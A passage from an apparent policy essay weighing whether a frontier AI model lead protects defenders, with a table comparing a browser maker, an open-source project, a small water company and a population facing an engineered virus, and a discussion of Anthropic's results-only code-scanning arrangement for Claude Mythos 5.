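A lead at the frontier protects people from weaker models when three conditions all hold. The people who need protection must get the benefit of the stronger model, they must be able to act on it within the lag, and the defence must improve as models do. The table applies these conditions to four cases.

| Case | Do defenders benefit from the stronger model? | Can they act within four to seven months? | Do better models make the defence better? |
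|---|---|---|---|
| A browser maker with automatic updates | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| A volunteer open-source project | Often, through other people's reports | For about an eighth of reported flaws | Yes, if someone can review the patches |
| A small water company with old equipment | Rarely | Often not | A little, but basic security matters more |
| A population facing a new engineered virus | Partly, through vaccine design | No | Mainly at the design stage |

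Only the browser maker clearly meets all three conditions. Supporters of a frontier lead tend to have software companies like it in mind, but an attacker can target the water company instead.

The access condition is difficult because wider access makes a lead harder to keep. Project Glasswing began with about 50 partners, and Poireault links to a report that Anthropic later added 150 more. Anthropic writes that millions of organisations and developers are vulnerable. If Anthropic gave them all access to the model, criminals would get access too, and rivals could train their own models on its answers.

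As a compromise, Anthropic has since August 2026 let more customers scan their code with Claude Mythos 5 but shown them only the results. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) describes the arrangement, which includes $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. It lets more defenders benefit from the lead while limiting misuse of the model. However, the recipients still have to fix what the scan finds. Credits can pay for a model to draft the patches, but the open-source projects are short of people to check them.
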